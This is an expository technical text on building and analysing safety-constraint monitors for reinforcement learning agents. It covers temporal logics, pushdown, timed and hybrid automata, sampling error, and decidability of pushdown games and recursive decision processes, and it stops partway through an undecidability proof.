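Temporal logics describe sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "next". The most common one, linear temporal logic, can express only constraints that a finite automaton can monitor. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan, in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, extended it to a logic called CaRet. Its "abstract next" operator, ○ᵃ, jumps from a call straight to the matching return and skips everything in between. If A is true at every entry to and exit from an A zone, half of the zone constraint becomes

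□[(call ∧ A) → ¬○ᵃ¬A].

The formula means that whenever the robot enters an A zone, the matching exit is not from the other kind of zone. The double negation makes the formula true if there is no matching exit. The simpler ending ○ᵃA would require the robot to leave eventually, and no finite history could prove that it never will.

CaRet also has an operator that refers to the innermost open call and can express rules about the whole stack. For example, a designer could require that the robot enter a B zone only while an A zone is open.

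A monitor has seen only the past, so formulas about the past are easier to convert. Roşu, Chen and Ball (2008), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, defined a past-time version of CaRet and an algorithm that turns its formulas into monitors. In this logic, half of the zone constraint is

exitA → (abstractly previously) enterA.

At a return, "abstractly previously" refers to the matching call, so the formula requires every exit from an A zone to match an entry into an A zone.

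The logic splits each entry into two steps, "call" and "begin", and each exit into "end" and "return". The translation function therefore has to produce two events for each entry or exit, with enterA true at the call and exitA true at the return. For this formula the algorithm produces a monitor with a single bit β, initially 0, and a stack of bits. At every event the monitor does the following:

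1. If the event is "begin", push β.
2. Output "true" if exitA is false or β is 1, and otherwise output "false".
3. Set β to 1 if enterA is true, and otherwise to 0.
4. If the event is "end", pop the top bit into β.

On the forbidden sequence "enter A, enter B, exit A", it runs as follows:

| Event | Output | β afterwards | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| call (enterA) | true | 1 | empty |
| begin | true | 0 | 1 |
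| call (enterB) | true | 0 | 1 |
| begin | true | 0 | 0 1 |
| end | true | 0 | 1 |
| return (exitA) | false | 0 | 1 |

Each bit on the stack records whether an open zone is an A zone. The "end" event retrieves the 0 for the B zone, so the output at "return" is "false". If the robot had left B first, the next "end" would have retrieved the 1 and the exit from A would have passed. Adding the same formula for B adds a second bit per open zone.

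In general, the monitor needs one stack bit per open call for each abstract operator, and one ordinary bit for each standard temporal operator. Roşu and colleagues' largest example combines four conditions on a program that enters the second phase of a critical task, and its monitor needs five stack bits and four ordinary ones. Their monitors evaluate each moment separately, so the output can return to "true" after a violation. Roşu and colleagues chose this so that a program could run recovery code and continue. A designer who wants a permanent verdict has to add a bit that stays set after the first "false".

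### Reporting violations as early as possible

The zone monitor reports every bad prefix at its last event. Other pushdown monitors can report late, because the information that shows a violation is inevitable may be deep in the stack.

Suppose the robot must eventually leave every zone it enters, in reverse order, and may not leave an A zone after a "seal" event. The sequence "enter A, enter B, seal" is then a bad prefix, because the robot can never leave A correctly. But the top of the stack is B, and a monitor that only checks exits as they happen will report nothing until the robot leaves A, or ever if the robot stays inside.

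Decker and colleagues distinguish two requirements for such cases. Impartiality means that the monitor returns "true" or "false" only if no continuation could change the verdict. A monitor that always returns "inconclusive" meets this requirement but is useless. Anticipation means that the monitor returns "true" or "false" as soon as no continuation could change the verdict.

An anticipatory monitor can be built using a known result from verification. For any pushdown automaton, there is a finite automaton that reads the contents of the stack and determines whether an allowed continuation still exists. Reading the whole stack after every event would be slow, so the monitor stores the finite automaton's state alongside each symbol it pushes. A push computes the new state from the one just below, and a pop uncovers the earlier state, so the monitor only needs to check the top of the stack.

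One extra bit per stack symbol is enough for the "seal" constraint. The bit records whether there is an A at that position or below. The first two events push (A, 1) and (B, 1). When "seal" arrives, the monitor reads the 1 at the top and reports the violation immediately. The agent then receives the cost at the step that made the violation inevitable, which makes it easier for the agent to learn what went wrong.

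The method works for every visibly pushdown constraint, but generating a monitor from a formula can be slow. In the worst case, Decker and colleagues' construction takes doubly exponential time in the length of a CaRet formula for an impartial monitor and triply exponential time for an anticipatory one. The designer does this only once, before training. Because the method analyses only the constraint, it cannot detect that the robot has too little battery left to reach an exit. Detecting that would require analysing games or decision processes with a stack.

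### Combining constraints

A robot usually has to satisfy several constraints at once. The simplest solution is to run one monitor for each constraint and report a violation when any of them does. The time and memory needed per step are the sums of what the individual monitors need. The agent's learning problem grows faster, because the monitors' numbers of possible configurations are multiplied together.

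Some pairs of pushdown monitors cannot be combined into one monitor with a single stack, because deterministic context-free languages, the sets of sequences that deterministic pushdown automata accept, are not closed under intersection. The two independent resource counts from the previous section are an example. Their monitors can still run side by side, but methods for analysing a system with one stack do not apply to the pair.

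Visibly pushdown monitors can be combined if they divide the events into calls, returns and local events in the same way. Alur and Madhusudan's construction pairs the two states and, at each call, pushes a pair of symbols. This works because both stacks always have the same height. Suppose a second monitor checks that the robot enters B zones only while an A zone is open. Its state records whether an A zone is open. At each entry, it pushes the value from before the entry, and at the matching exit it restores that value. After "enter A, enter B", the combined stack is (B, 1)(A, 0)⊥, where the second part of each pair shows whether an A zone was already open at that entry.

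The two resource monitors cannot combine in this way because they classify events differently. Acquiring resource A is a call for one and a local event for the other. They could share a classification if every acquisition were a call and every release a return, but then releasing an A could pop the symbol for a B, and the monitors would lose their separate counts.

A combined monitor can also report some violations earlier. Suppose one constraint requires the robot to turn left immediately after an alarm, and another requires it to turn right. When the alarm sounds, neither separate monitor reports a violation, because the robot could still satisfy either constraint alone. But it can't satisfy both, so the alarm completes a bad prefix. If both are visibly pushdown constraints that classify events as calls, returns and internal events in the same way, an anticipatory monitor for the combination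 reports the violation at the alarm. No algorithm can do the same for every pair of pushdown monitors, because it is undecidable whether two context-free languages have any sequence in common.

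## Writing and running a timed or hybrid monitor

A pushdown monitor changes only when it reads an event. The variables of a timed or hybrid monitor also change between events, so its next configuration depends on how much time has passed. The translation function must therefore attach a duration to each event. This duration is constant if the agent acts at fixed intervals.

### The formal definition

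A hybrid monitor consists of:

- a finite set Q of modes, with an initial mode q_0 and a subset V of violating modes
- a finite set X of real-valued variables, each with an initial value
- a flow for each mode, which gives the rate of change of every variable
- an invariant for each mode, a condition that the variables must meet while the monitor stays in that mode
- a finite set of switches between modes, each with an event, a guard (a condition that the variables must meet at the moment of the switch) and a reset (new values for some of the variables).

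*Membership Questions for Timed and Hybrid Automata* (Alur, Kurshan and Viswanathan, 1998) defines hybrid automata in nearly the same way, but without violating modes. The monitor's configuration is the pair (q, v), where q is the current mode and v gives the values of the variables. While time passes, the mode stays the same and the variables follow that mode's flow. A switch changes the mode and applies the reset, and takes no time. Some switches can be silent, as in a pushdown automaton. The monitor has to leave a mode when staying longer would break the mode's invariant.

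### The motor-heat monitor

Suppose a motor has no temperature sensor, so the monitor has to estimate its heat h. The heat starts at 0, rises by 1 per second under load and falls by 0.5 per second when the motor is idle. It never goes below 0, and the constraint is violated if it exceeds 10. The translation function produces the events "load on" and "load off".

| Mode | Rate of h | Invariant | Switches |
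|---|---|---|---|
| cold (initial) | 0 | h = 0 | "load on" to load |
| load | 1 | h ≤ 10 | "load off" to idle; silent switch to violation when h = 10 |
| idle | −0.5 | h ≥ 0 | "load on" to load; silent switch to cold when h = 0 |
| violation | 0 | none | none |

The monitor ignores any event for which its mode has no switch. No switch resets h, because the motor keeps its heat when the load changes. If the motor runs for 6 seconds, rests for 4 and then runs again, the monitor does the following:

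| Time | Event | Heat | Mode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | load on | 0 | load |
| 6 s | load off | 6 | idle |
| 10 s | load on | 4 | load |
| 16 s | none | 10 | violation |

The constraint allows a heat of exactly 10, and in continuous time there is no first moment at which the heat exceeds 10. The monitor therefore switches at the last permitted moment, 16 seconds after the start. If "load off" arrives at exactly that moment, the heat never exceeds 10, so the designer should give events priority over silent switches.

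The "cold" mode keeps h from falling below 0. Without it, 30 seconds of rest would take h from 0 to −15, and the motor could then run for 25 seconds before the monitor reported anything.

This monitor takes only a few lines of code. After d seconds, the program replaces h with h + d under load, or with max(0, h − d/2) otherwise, and reports a violation if h is above 10. However, a motor that stays on for an hour produces no events after the first, so a program that waits for an event reports the violation an hour late. The translation function should therefore produce an event at every agent step, even if nothing has changed, which limits the delay to one step.

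### Timed and rectangular automata

A timed automaton is a hybrid automaton in which every variable is a clock. Each clock runs at rate 1 in every mode, guards compare clocks with constants, and a reset sets a clock to 0. In *A Theory of Timed Automata*, Alur and Dill give an example in which the events a, b, c and d repeat in that order. Each c must come less than 1 time unit after the preceding a, and each d more than 2 time units after the preceding b. The automaton resets clock x at a and tests it at c, and resets clock y at b and tests it at d. It needs two clocks because the two periods overlap.

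When c comes too late, Alur and Dill's automaton has no possible move and so rejects the sequence. A constraint monitor instead needs an explicit switch to a violating mode. Any event after the deadline should trigger that switch, because c might never come.

In a rectangular automaton, each rate can take any value in a fixed interval, and every condition compares a single variable with constants. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm per second or rises by 1 to 3 cm per second, depending on the position of a valve. If the level starts at 50 cm and falls for 5 seconds, it ends between 30 and 40 cm. If it then rises for 5 seconds, it ends between 35 and 55 cm. A monitor that knows the valve's position can track the level by storing only its lowest and highest possible values.

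The same method works for a motor whose heating and cooling rates are uncertain. Suppose the heat rises by 0.9 to 1.1 per second under load and falls by 0.4 to 0.6 per second at rest. In the earlier trace, the heat is between 5.4 and 6.6 after 6 seconds, and between 3 and 5 after 10 seconds. The upper estimate reaches 10 after about 14.5 seconds and the lower one after about 17.8. A monitor that reports a violation at the earlier time never misses one but may raise a false alarm, while waiting until the later time avoids false alarms but may miss a violation.

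Henzinger and colleagues call a rectangular automaton "initialised" if it resets a variable whenever that variable's rate interval changes. The motor-heat monitor is not initialised, because its purpose is to keep the heat value from one mode to the next. This affects what an algorithm can decide before training, but not how the monitor runs.

### Composing the monitor with a system

In verification, a monitor is usually composed with a model of the system to form a larger automaton. Jean-François Raskin does this in an introduction to hybrid automata, using the monitor to express a safety property. Each mode of the composition pairs a mode of the system with a mode of the monitor. Time passes equally for both, and they switch together on shared events. The system is safe if the composition can never reach a pair that includes a violating mode of the monitor.

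This test is reliable only if the monitor never restricts the system. Suppose a designer forgot the silent switch from "load" to "violation". The invariant h ≤ 10 would then stop time in the composition after 16 seconds, and no run would contain an overheated motor. The system would pass the test even if the motor could overheat. Every mode of a monitor therefore needs a response to every event, and a switch to another mode whenever its invariant is about to fail.

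The product in reinforcement learning is the same kind of composition, with the real or simulated environment in place of the model. The environment keeps running when the monitor has no move, so the same mistake appears as a crash or an unreported violation.

### What makes a monitor runnable

A hybrid automaton can be a valid specification but very hard to run. Alur, Kurshan and Viswanathan studied how hard it is to decide whether an automaton accepts a given sequence of events. Without silent switches, the problem is NP-complete for timed automata, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known, even if the sequence includes the exact time of every event. With silent switches, the problem is PSPACE-complete for timed automata and undecidable for linear hybrid automata, whose conditions and rates are linear inequalities.

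Much of the difficulty comes from the many paths the automaton might have taken. If the path is known, Alur and colleagues' method takes on the order of nm² steps to find event times that fit it, for n switches and m clocks. A monitor that runs alongside an agent should therefore leave only one possible path.

This requires a deterministic monitor. Roy and colleagues require that if two transitions leave the same state on the same event, no clock values satisfy both guards. Alur and Dill prove that some constraints can be expressed by a nondeterministic timed automaton but not by a deterministic one. An example is the rule that no two alarms may occur exactly one second apart. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which alarm will be the first of a forbidden pair and start a single clock there. A deterministic monitor has to time every alarm from the last second, and in continuous time there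 could be any number of them. If alarms can occur only at the agent's steps, which are 0.1 seconds apart, ten clocks are enough.

The events also have to show when the mode changes. Suppose the translation function checks the motor only once every 5 seconds and finds it idle twice in a row. The motor may have run in between, so its heat may have changed by anything from −2.5 to almost +5. The monitor can still use the rate interval from −0.5 to 1, but its estimate becomes much less precise. The silent switches in the motor-heat monitor don't cause this problem, because the value of h determines exactly when they happen.

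Finally, a program must calculate the variables at the end of each interval. If the rates are constant, this takes only a multiplication. A more realistic motor cools faster when it is hotter, for example as h(t) = h(0)e^(−kt). Neither rectangular nor linear hybrid automata allow a rate that depends on the variable itself, but a program can evaluate this formula just as easily. If a flow has no such formula, the program has to integrate it numerically and allow for the error.

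### Violations between samples

Suppose the motor does have a temperature sensor, but the monitor reads it only once every 6 seconds. The first reading is 9. The motor then runs for 2 seconds, which raises the heat to 11, and rests for 4 seconds, which brings it back to 9 for the second reading. The heat was above the limit for 3 seconds, but neither reading shows a violation, and a straight line between them stays at 9.

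One repair is to require a safety margin at every sample. Let Δ be the longest time between samples and E(Δ) the most that the signal can change in that time. Fainekos and Pappas (2007) prove in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* that if the samples satisfy the specification with a margin greater than E(Δ), the continuous signal satisfies it too. For a signal whose rate of change never exceeds L in either direction, E(Δ) = LΔ.

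The motor's heat changes by at most 1 per second. With 6 seconds between samples, the margin has to exceed 6, so the theorem guarantees safety only if every reading is below 4. With half a second between samples, every reading only has to be below 9.5. If the margin is too small, the theorem doesn't establish whether the motor is safe, and Fainekos and Pappas suggest sampling more often.

Fainekos and Pappas give the example of the signal sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 time units. Its rate of change never exceeds 3, so it can change by at most 0.6 between samples. The specification requires that whenever the signal reaches 1.5, it later falls to −1 within a certain period. The samples satisfy this with a margin of about 0.74, which is more than 0.6, so the continuous signal satisfies it too. For a hybrid system, Fainekos and Pappas use the largest rate bound of any mode. The motor's margin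 would therefore stay at 1 per second even while the motor rests.

A timed requirement can also be trivially true if no sample falls in the period it covers. For example, "p holds throughout the period from 1 to 2 seconds" is true of samples taken at 0 and 3 seconds. Fainekos and Pappas therefore require the time between samples to be shorter than every period in the specification. They also tighten the periods, so an event that must happen between 3 and 6 seconds has to appear in a sample between 3 + Δ and 6 − Δ.

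A monitor can be more precise if it uses separate bounds for rising and falling, along with the reading at each end. Suppose two readings a and b are Δ seconds apart. The heat reaches the highest possible peak if the motor first runs for u seconds and then rests, where

a + u − 0.5(Δ − u) = b, so u = (b − a + 0.5Δ)/1.5.

If two readings of 9 are 6 seconds apart, u = 2 and the peak could be 11, so the monitor has to raise an alarm. If they are 1 second apart, the peak is at most 9.33, so the motor must have stayed within its limit. The margin theorem gives no verdict in the second case because it requires readings below 9.

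*Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) extends this idea to systems that can change mode between samples. The monitor uses a "bounding model", a linear hybrid automaton that includes everything the real system can do and possibly more. The monitor raises an alert if some behaviour of the model fits all the samples and breaks the constraint.

In their main example, a server receives the positions of two cars every 10 seconds and has to determine whether they have touched:

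| Time | Front car | Rear car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 35 m |
| 10 s | 123 m | 117 m |
| 20 s | 203 m | 201 m |

From the first reading alone, the cars might collide within 10 seconds. The front car would get to 115 m at its lowest speed of 7.5 m/s, while the rear car could reach 125 m at 9 m/s. The second reading rules this out, because no behaviour of the model includes a collision and still ends with the front car at 123 m and the rear car at 117 m. However, both cars could have been at 153 m 4 seconds after the second reading, before the third was taken. The monitor therefore raises an alert, although the front car is ahead in every reading.

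The first 10 seconds show that a verdict can become more precise once the next sample arrives. The added precision helps in assigning costs but comes too late for a shield.

If the bounding model includes all of the system's behaviour, the absence of an alert proves that the constraint held. Alerts can still be false, and in a constrained decision process a false alert adds cost to a safe trajectory. A policy that keeps the total expected cost within the limit therefore also keeps the expected cost of real violations within it, but the agent may give up reward to avoid safe behaviour.

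Waga and colleagues measured how often this happens in a robot navigation benchmark, using 100 simulated runs and sampling intervals from 0.1 to 1 second. Runs that came close to a violation tended to cause false alarms even with short intervals. They judged a 0.6-second interval reasonable for a designer who accepts false alarms in runs that come within 0.15 of the robot's velocity limit. Errors don't build up in this setting, because each new sample replaces the estimate with a measurement. The motor without a sensor has no such correction, so its estimates get less certain over time.

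The general problem is undecidable because mode changes don't appear in the samples. Waga and colleagues' algorithms may therefore never finish, but any answer they give is correct. Their tool processed 100,000 samples in about 21 seconds for a model with two variables, but took more than nine minutes on average to process ten samples for a model with seven. These experiments didn't include a learning agent, and a learner that simulates millions of steps would need a much simpler monitor.

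### Digital and real-valued clocks

Alur and Dill distinguish two models of a digital clock, which shows only whole units of time. In the first, events happen only at whole-numbered times, which suits an agent that acts once per unit. In the second, events can happen at any time, but the record contains only the clock's reading. Two events with readings of 3 and 5 may then be anything between 1 and 3 units apart, so a monitor cannot determine whether the second event met a deadline of 2 units. To avoid missing violations, it has to treat such cases as late.

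Roy and colleagues study both digital and real-valued clocks in their timed reward machines. These machines define rewards rather than constraints, but their clocks work like those in a constraint monitor. Each transition has an event, a guard, a set of clocks to reset and a reward. A state can also have a reward or cost for each unit of time the agent waits in it.

The agent chooses a pair (d, a), which means "wait for d time units, then take action a". The action takes one unit, so every clock advances by d + 1. The machine then takes the transition whose guard is satisfied by the new clock values, outputs that transition's reward and resets the clocks the transition lists. With digital clocks, d is a whole number, and with real-valued clocks it can be any number from 0 up to a maximum.

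That maximum is M, the largest constant in any guard, because waiting longer than M leads to the same transitions as waiting exactly M. If waiting is penalized and the agent's remaining return is positive, the shorter wait is also at least as good.

Roy and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes the same three moves in two trajectories but waits at different points. The agent earns 5 for the first move and 10 for the third. The penalty per unit of waiting is 2 before the first move, 1 before the second and 4 before the third. The discount factor is 0.9 per unit of time.

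| | Waits before the three moves | Clock after each move | Return with digital clocks | Return with real-valued clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 5, 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Trajectory 2 | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

With digital clocks, the two returns are

[5 − 2(1 + 0.9)] − 0.9³ × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 6.4 and
[5 − 2(1 + 0.9)] + 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) ≈ 5.1.

Both trajectories take 6 units, but the second includes a wait where waiting is penalized most. An ordinary reward machine would treat them alike because it tracks only the order of events. The returns are slightly higher with real-valued clocks because the penalty for waiting builds up continuously over each unit, so it is discounted more than with digital clocks, which apply the whole penalty at the start of the unit.

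Real-valued clocks can also leave the agent without an optimal policy. In the earlier example, waiting a tenth of a unit earns about 11.1, and shorter waits earn more, approaching about 11.3 as the wait approaches zero. No policy reaches that limit because the guard requires a wait longer than zero. A designer can usually avoid this problem by writing constraints that include the boundary value, such as "at most 14".

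### From a timed reward to a constraint

Roy and colleagues show how to turn one of their machines into a monitor for a timed task by setting the reward for completing the task to 1 and every other reward to 0. Apart from discounting, the agent then maximises its probability of success. This is still an objective, so nothing limits how often the agent may fail.

For a constraint, the designer replaces the rewards with costs and adds a violating state. For example, the taxi must pick up its passenger while the clock y is at most 14. The designer adds transitions to the violating state from every state before the pickup, to be taken on any event if y > 14. Each of these transitions has a cost of 1, and all others have a cost of 0. If the new transitions required the pickup event, a taxi that never picked up its passenger would never violate the constraint. The agent's reward for driving comes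 from the environment or from a separate reward machine.

The designer also has to reconsider discounting, because waiting in a timed reward machine lowers the weight of everything that comes later. Suppose a deadline starts when the taxi enters a certain zone, and the agent expects to miss it. Waiting ten extra time units before entering would cut the discounted penalty for the violation to about a third (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), although the passenger would be no better off. An undiscounted penalty removes the incentive to wait.

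## What can be decided before training: pushdown monitors

A pushdown monitor can run correctly and still be useless, either because no trajectory in the agent's environment can trigger it or because the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. If the monitor is a finite automaton, a designer can answer such questions before training by searching the finite product of the monitor and the environment. A stack makes this product infinite. Some of the questions still have fast algorithms, but others are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case.

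Most of these results come from verification, where the question is usually whether a system reaches a given state. They apply to constraints if that state is the monitor's violating state.

### Can the monitor ever report a violation?

Suppose the environment has finitely many states and the designer knows which transitions are possible. Each state p of the combined system pairs an environment state with a monitor state. An algorithm can collect summaries to search this system without listing every stack. A summary (p, X, q) means that the system can start in p with X on top of the stack and later be in q just after popping X. The algorithm starts with the summaries for single-step pops. It then adds (p, X, q) whenever a move from p pushes Y on top of X and leads to p′, and it already has the summaries (p′, Y, r) and (r, X, q).

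For a robot on a grid of 400 cells with two kinds of hazard zone, there are at most 400 × 400 × 2 = 320,000 summaries, so the algorithm must terminate. An ordinary graph search, which uses the summaries as shortcuts from a push to the matching pop, then determines whether the system can reach the violating state. The procedure takes polynomial time. Etessami and Yannakakis note in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* that chance does not make the question harder, because some policy has a positive probability of reaching a state if and only if some path leads there.

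If the monitor can never report a violation, either the environment makes violations impossible or there is a mistake. Suppose the translation function wrongly labels both kinds of zone "A". The stack then contains only As and every exit matches, so a robot that leaves its zones in the wrong order never triggers the monitor. Testing the monitor alone would miss the mistake, because "enter A, exit B" does trigger the monitor. A search of the combined system shows that this sequence never occurs.

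### Does one constraint imply another?

If one constraint implies a second, the designer can drop the second constraint's monitor, so the agent has fewer configurations to learn from. The implication fails if some sequence violates the second constraint but not the first. For finite automata, a search through pairs of states either finds such a sequence or rules it out.

No algorithm can decide whether one deterministic pushdown monitor's constraint implies another's. Such an algorithm could also determine whether two deterministic pushdown automata, M₁ and M₂, accept any sequence in common, which is undecidable. If the first constraint requires M₁ to accept the events before any "end" event, and the second requires M₂ to reject them, then the first implies the second exactly when M₁ and M₂ accept no common sequence.

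Checking whether two monitors are equivalent is easier than checking implication. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that an algorithm can determine whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same sequences. A designer who has simplified a monitor could in principle use such an algorithm to confirm that the constraint is unchanged, but the known upper bounds on its running time are enormous.

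It is decidable whether the property checked by one visibly pushdown monitor implies the property checked by a second, provided both monitors classify events in the same way. The designer combines the monitors with Alur and Madhusudan's pairing construction and searches for a reachable configuration in which only the second monitor has reported a violation. This takes polynomial time for deterministic monitors.

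For example, suppose the first constraint requires the robot to leave its zones in reverse order of entry, and the second forbids it from leaving more zones than it has entered. The second monitor reports a violation only at an exit with an empty stack, where the first monitor reports one too. The first constraint therefore implies the second, but not the reverse, because "enter A, enter B, exit A" violates only the first.

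### Can the agent always avoid a violation?

Raman and colleagues' buffer example showed that a constraint can be impossible to enforce when the agent doesn't control some events. If the monitor has a stack, deciding whether the agent can enforce the constraint becomes a pushdown game. The agent chooses actions, an opponent chooses among the environment's possible responses, and the agent loses if the monitor reaches a violating state.

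Solving the game also shows whether the agent can keep the probability of a violation at exactly 0. Every violation happens after finitely many steps, so any series of responses that leads to one has a positive probability. A policy therefore has a violation probability of 0 only if it wins against every opponent. Etessami and Yannakakis use this argument to show that the answer does not depend on the exact probabilities.

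Walukiewicz, in *Pushdown processes*, gives an algorithm that finds the winner of a pushdown game in exponential time. It relies on the fact that while a symbol X is on the stack, nothing beneath X affects the moves available. The lower part of the stack matters only after X is gone. So the agent does not need to consider the whole stack, only the set of states in which it can afford to be when it pops X. For each combination of a state, a top symbol and such a set, the algorithm determines whether the agent can avoid a violation and ensure that any pop of X leads to a state in the set. (Walukiewicz allows more general goals, which require several sets per symbol.)

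The "seal" constraint, which forbids the robot from leaving an A zone after a "seal" event, shows what these sets contain. Suppose the environment can order the robot out of the building at any time, and the robot, now in a B zone, could take a shortcut that causes a "seal". If an A zone is further down the stack, the robot has to leave B unsealed, so the set for B is {unsealed}. If only B zones are below, the set is {unsealed, sealed}, and the robot can take the shortcut.

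If the system can be in any of n states after a pop, there are 2^n possible sets. Ten states give 1,024 sets, and 100 give about 10^30. No algorithm can avoid exponential growth in every case, because the problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. However, n includes only the states that can follow a pop, so a large building whose zones each have a single door may still be manageable.

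The agent's strategy may need a stack too. If the environment chooses which zones the robot enters and then orders it out, the robot has to remember the order of entry, and no finite memory is enough for every nesting depth. Walukiewicz proves that whenever the agent can win, a pushdown automaton can carry out a winning strategy by storing the relevant sets alongside the stack symbols. This automaton may be exponentially larger than the one that defines the game, and a shield based on it would have to store the whole automaton.

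### Monitors that only count

Games are easier to analyse if the monitor has only one counter. Serre points out in *Parity games played on transition graphs of one-counter processes* that the proof of EXPTIME-hardness uses the stack to write out another machine's computation, which requires several stack symbols. A counter has only one besides the bottom marker.

Serre represents the counter as a position on an endless tape that reads ⊥ followed by 1s, where adding one moves right and subtracting one moves left. The game then becomes a question about an automaton that moves in both directions along this tape. An algorithm can answer that question with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. The algorithm may still take exponential time, but it avoids the exponential memory that a table of sets can require. Serre also gives a weaker lower bound, showing that the problem is at least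 as hard as answering one NP question and one co-NP question together.

If a monitor has two counters that it can test for zero, even the first question, whether it ever reports a violation, is undecidable. Such a monitor can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given line.

Removing the zero tests does not help once the environment involves chance. In *Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs*, Abdulla, Ciobanu and colleagues (2015) study decision processes with counters that can block a move only by being too low. They prove that no algorithm can determine whether the agent can reach a target state with probability 1 when there are two counters, though the problem is decidable with one. In the proof, when the agent claims that a counter is zero, the environment may check the claim with a random move that tries to lower the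 counter. This move is possible only if the claim is false, and it sends the agent to a trap.

### Chance and recursive decision processes

A violation probability of exactly 0 is often unrealistic. In that case, the designer wants to know whether any policy can keep the probability within a set limit.

The product of a finite decision process and a pushdown monitor is a recursive Markov decision process. Each of its components is a finite decision process with entry states and exit states, and there is one component for each stack symbol:

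| In the product | In the recursive decision process |
|---|---|
| The monitor pushes X | The current component calls the component for X |
| The stack stays the same | The process moves within the current component |
| The monitor pops X | The component for X returns through one of its exits |
| Stack contents | List of unfinished calls |

The exits work like the return value of a procedure. After a pop, the process continues from a particular environment state and monitor state, so the component needs a separate exit for each such pair that a pop can lead to. The number of exits largely determines what an algorithm can decide.

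If the policy is already fixed, the analysis works for any number of exits. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Pushdown Automata*, Esparza, Kučera and Mayr (2006) study systems in which every choice is random. They prove that an algorithm can determine whether the probability of reaching a given set of configurations is above or below any rational threshold, and can approximate that probability to any precision. This covers a trained top-k policy in a finite environment with known probabilities, because such a policy depends on only a bounded part of the stack.

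They also point out that when a system has a stack, whether an event is certain can depend on the exact probabilities. Suppose a policy starts in one open zone and, at each step, enters a new zone with probability x or leaves the most recently entered one. It eventually leaves every zone with probability 1 if x is at most 1/2, and with probability (1 − x)/x if x is larger. With x = 0.51, this is about 0.96. In a finite system, certainty depends only on which transitions are possible, so a small error in an estimated probability could not change whether the event is certain.

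### When every component has one exit

Single-exit processes remain decidable even when the agent has choices. Suppose a maintenance robot can do each job quickly or carefully. A job may create two more jobs, which the robot has to finish first, and every finished job leaves the robot in the same state.

| Way of working | Finishes the job directly | Opens two more jobs | Causes a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
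| Fast | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Careful | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Let x be the highest probability with which the robot can finish a job, including any jobs it opens, without a violation. If the job opens two more, both have to succeed, which has probability x². Therefore

x = max(0.55 + 0.40x², 0.39 + 0.60x²).

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that the smallest non-negative solution of such equations is the correct one. Here it is about 0.817, which the robot achieves by always working fast. Always working carefully makes each job five times less likely to cause a violation but gives only about 0.623, because each careful job opens 1.2 new jobs on average and the robot may never finish.

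The exact solution is (1 − √0.12)/0.8, which is irrational. Algorithms for single-exit processes therefore compare the answer with a threshold or approximate it. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that comparing it with any threshold takes at most polynomial space, and that checking whether it is exactly 1 takes polynomial time. Later, with Alistair Stewart, they gave a polynomial-time method for approximating it to any precision. In the single-exit case, the agent also always has an optimal policy that ignores the stack. Hahn and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm, Recursive Q-learning, converges in this case if every policy finishes in finite expected time.

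Most monitored environments have more than one exit per component. If a hazard zone has two doors, the robot's position on leaving depends on which door it used. Even with one door, the robot may leave with different amounts of charge or cargo, and each combination needs its own exit. Merging the exits would erase information that affects what happens next.

Restoring that information with a second monitor doesn't help. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that analysing single-exit processes becomes undecidable when the agent must also satisfy a constraint given by a fixed finite automaton. They merge the exits of a multi-exit process into one and let the agent choose where to continue after each return. The automaton rejects any choice that doesn't match the exit the original process would have used, so the new process is as hard to analyse as the original.

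### Why several exits make the problem undecidable

The proof for several exits uses a probabilistic finite automaton, which moves from state i to state j with a fixed probability T_a[i, j] when it reads letter a. It accepts a word w with probability P(w), the chance that it ends in its accepting state. No algorithm can determine, for every such automaton and threshold λ, whether some word has P(w) ≥ λ. Etessami and Yannakakis cite a proof that this remains true for automata with two letters and 46 states.

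A constraint can encode this problem as a word-repetition task with two phases:

1. The agent writes a word, one letter at a time, and the monitor pushes each letter. The agent decides when to stop.
2. The agent must repeat the word in reverse, and the monitor pops each letter. The environment meanwhile runs the probabilistic automaton on the repeated letters.

The monitor reports a violation if a repeated letter does not match the top of the stack, if the agent ends the task before the stack is empty, or if the automaton is not in its accepting state at the end.

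A small automaton shows how this works. Its letters are "try", which opens a closed door half the time and leaves an open door open, and "walk", which takes the robot through an open door or into a closed one. It accepts if the robot gets through. If the agent writes "walk" followed by n tries, the repeated word is n tries followed by "walk", and the robot gets through unless every try failed:

| Tries | Probability of acceptance | Probability of a violation |
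|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

With λ = 0.9, four tries are enough. Without the stack, the agent could look at the door after each try and walk only once it was open, which would succeed with probability 1. The monitor prevents this by forcing the agent to choose the whole word before the first random event. The agent can watch the door during the second phase, but any letter other than the one on top of the stack is a violation.

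The general claim is that some policy finishes with probability 1 and has a violation probability of at most 1 − λ exactly when some word has P(w) ≥ λ. ("Finishes" means that the episode ends, with or without a violation.)

Suppose first that the automaton accepts some word w with probability P(w) ≥ λ. The agent writes w backwards and then repeats it correctly. The automaton then reads w, so the violation probability is 1 − P(w), which is at most 1 − λ.

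Now suppose that such a policy exists. It may choose its word at random, so let μ(w) be the probability that it writes w backwards. These probabilities add up to 1, because the policy always finishes and so cannot keep writing forever. Whatever it does in the second phase, its probability of avoiding a violation is at most

Σ_w μ(w) P(w).

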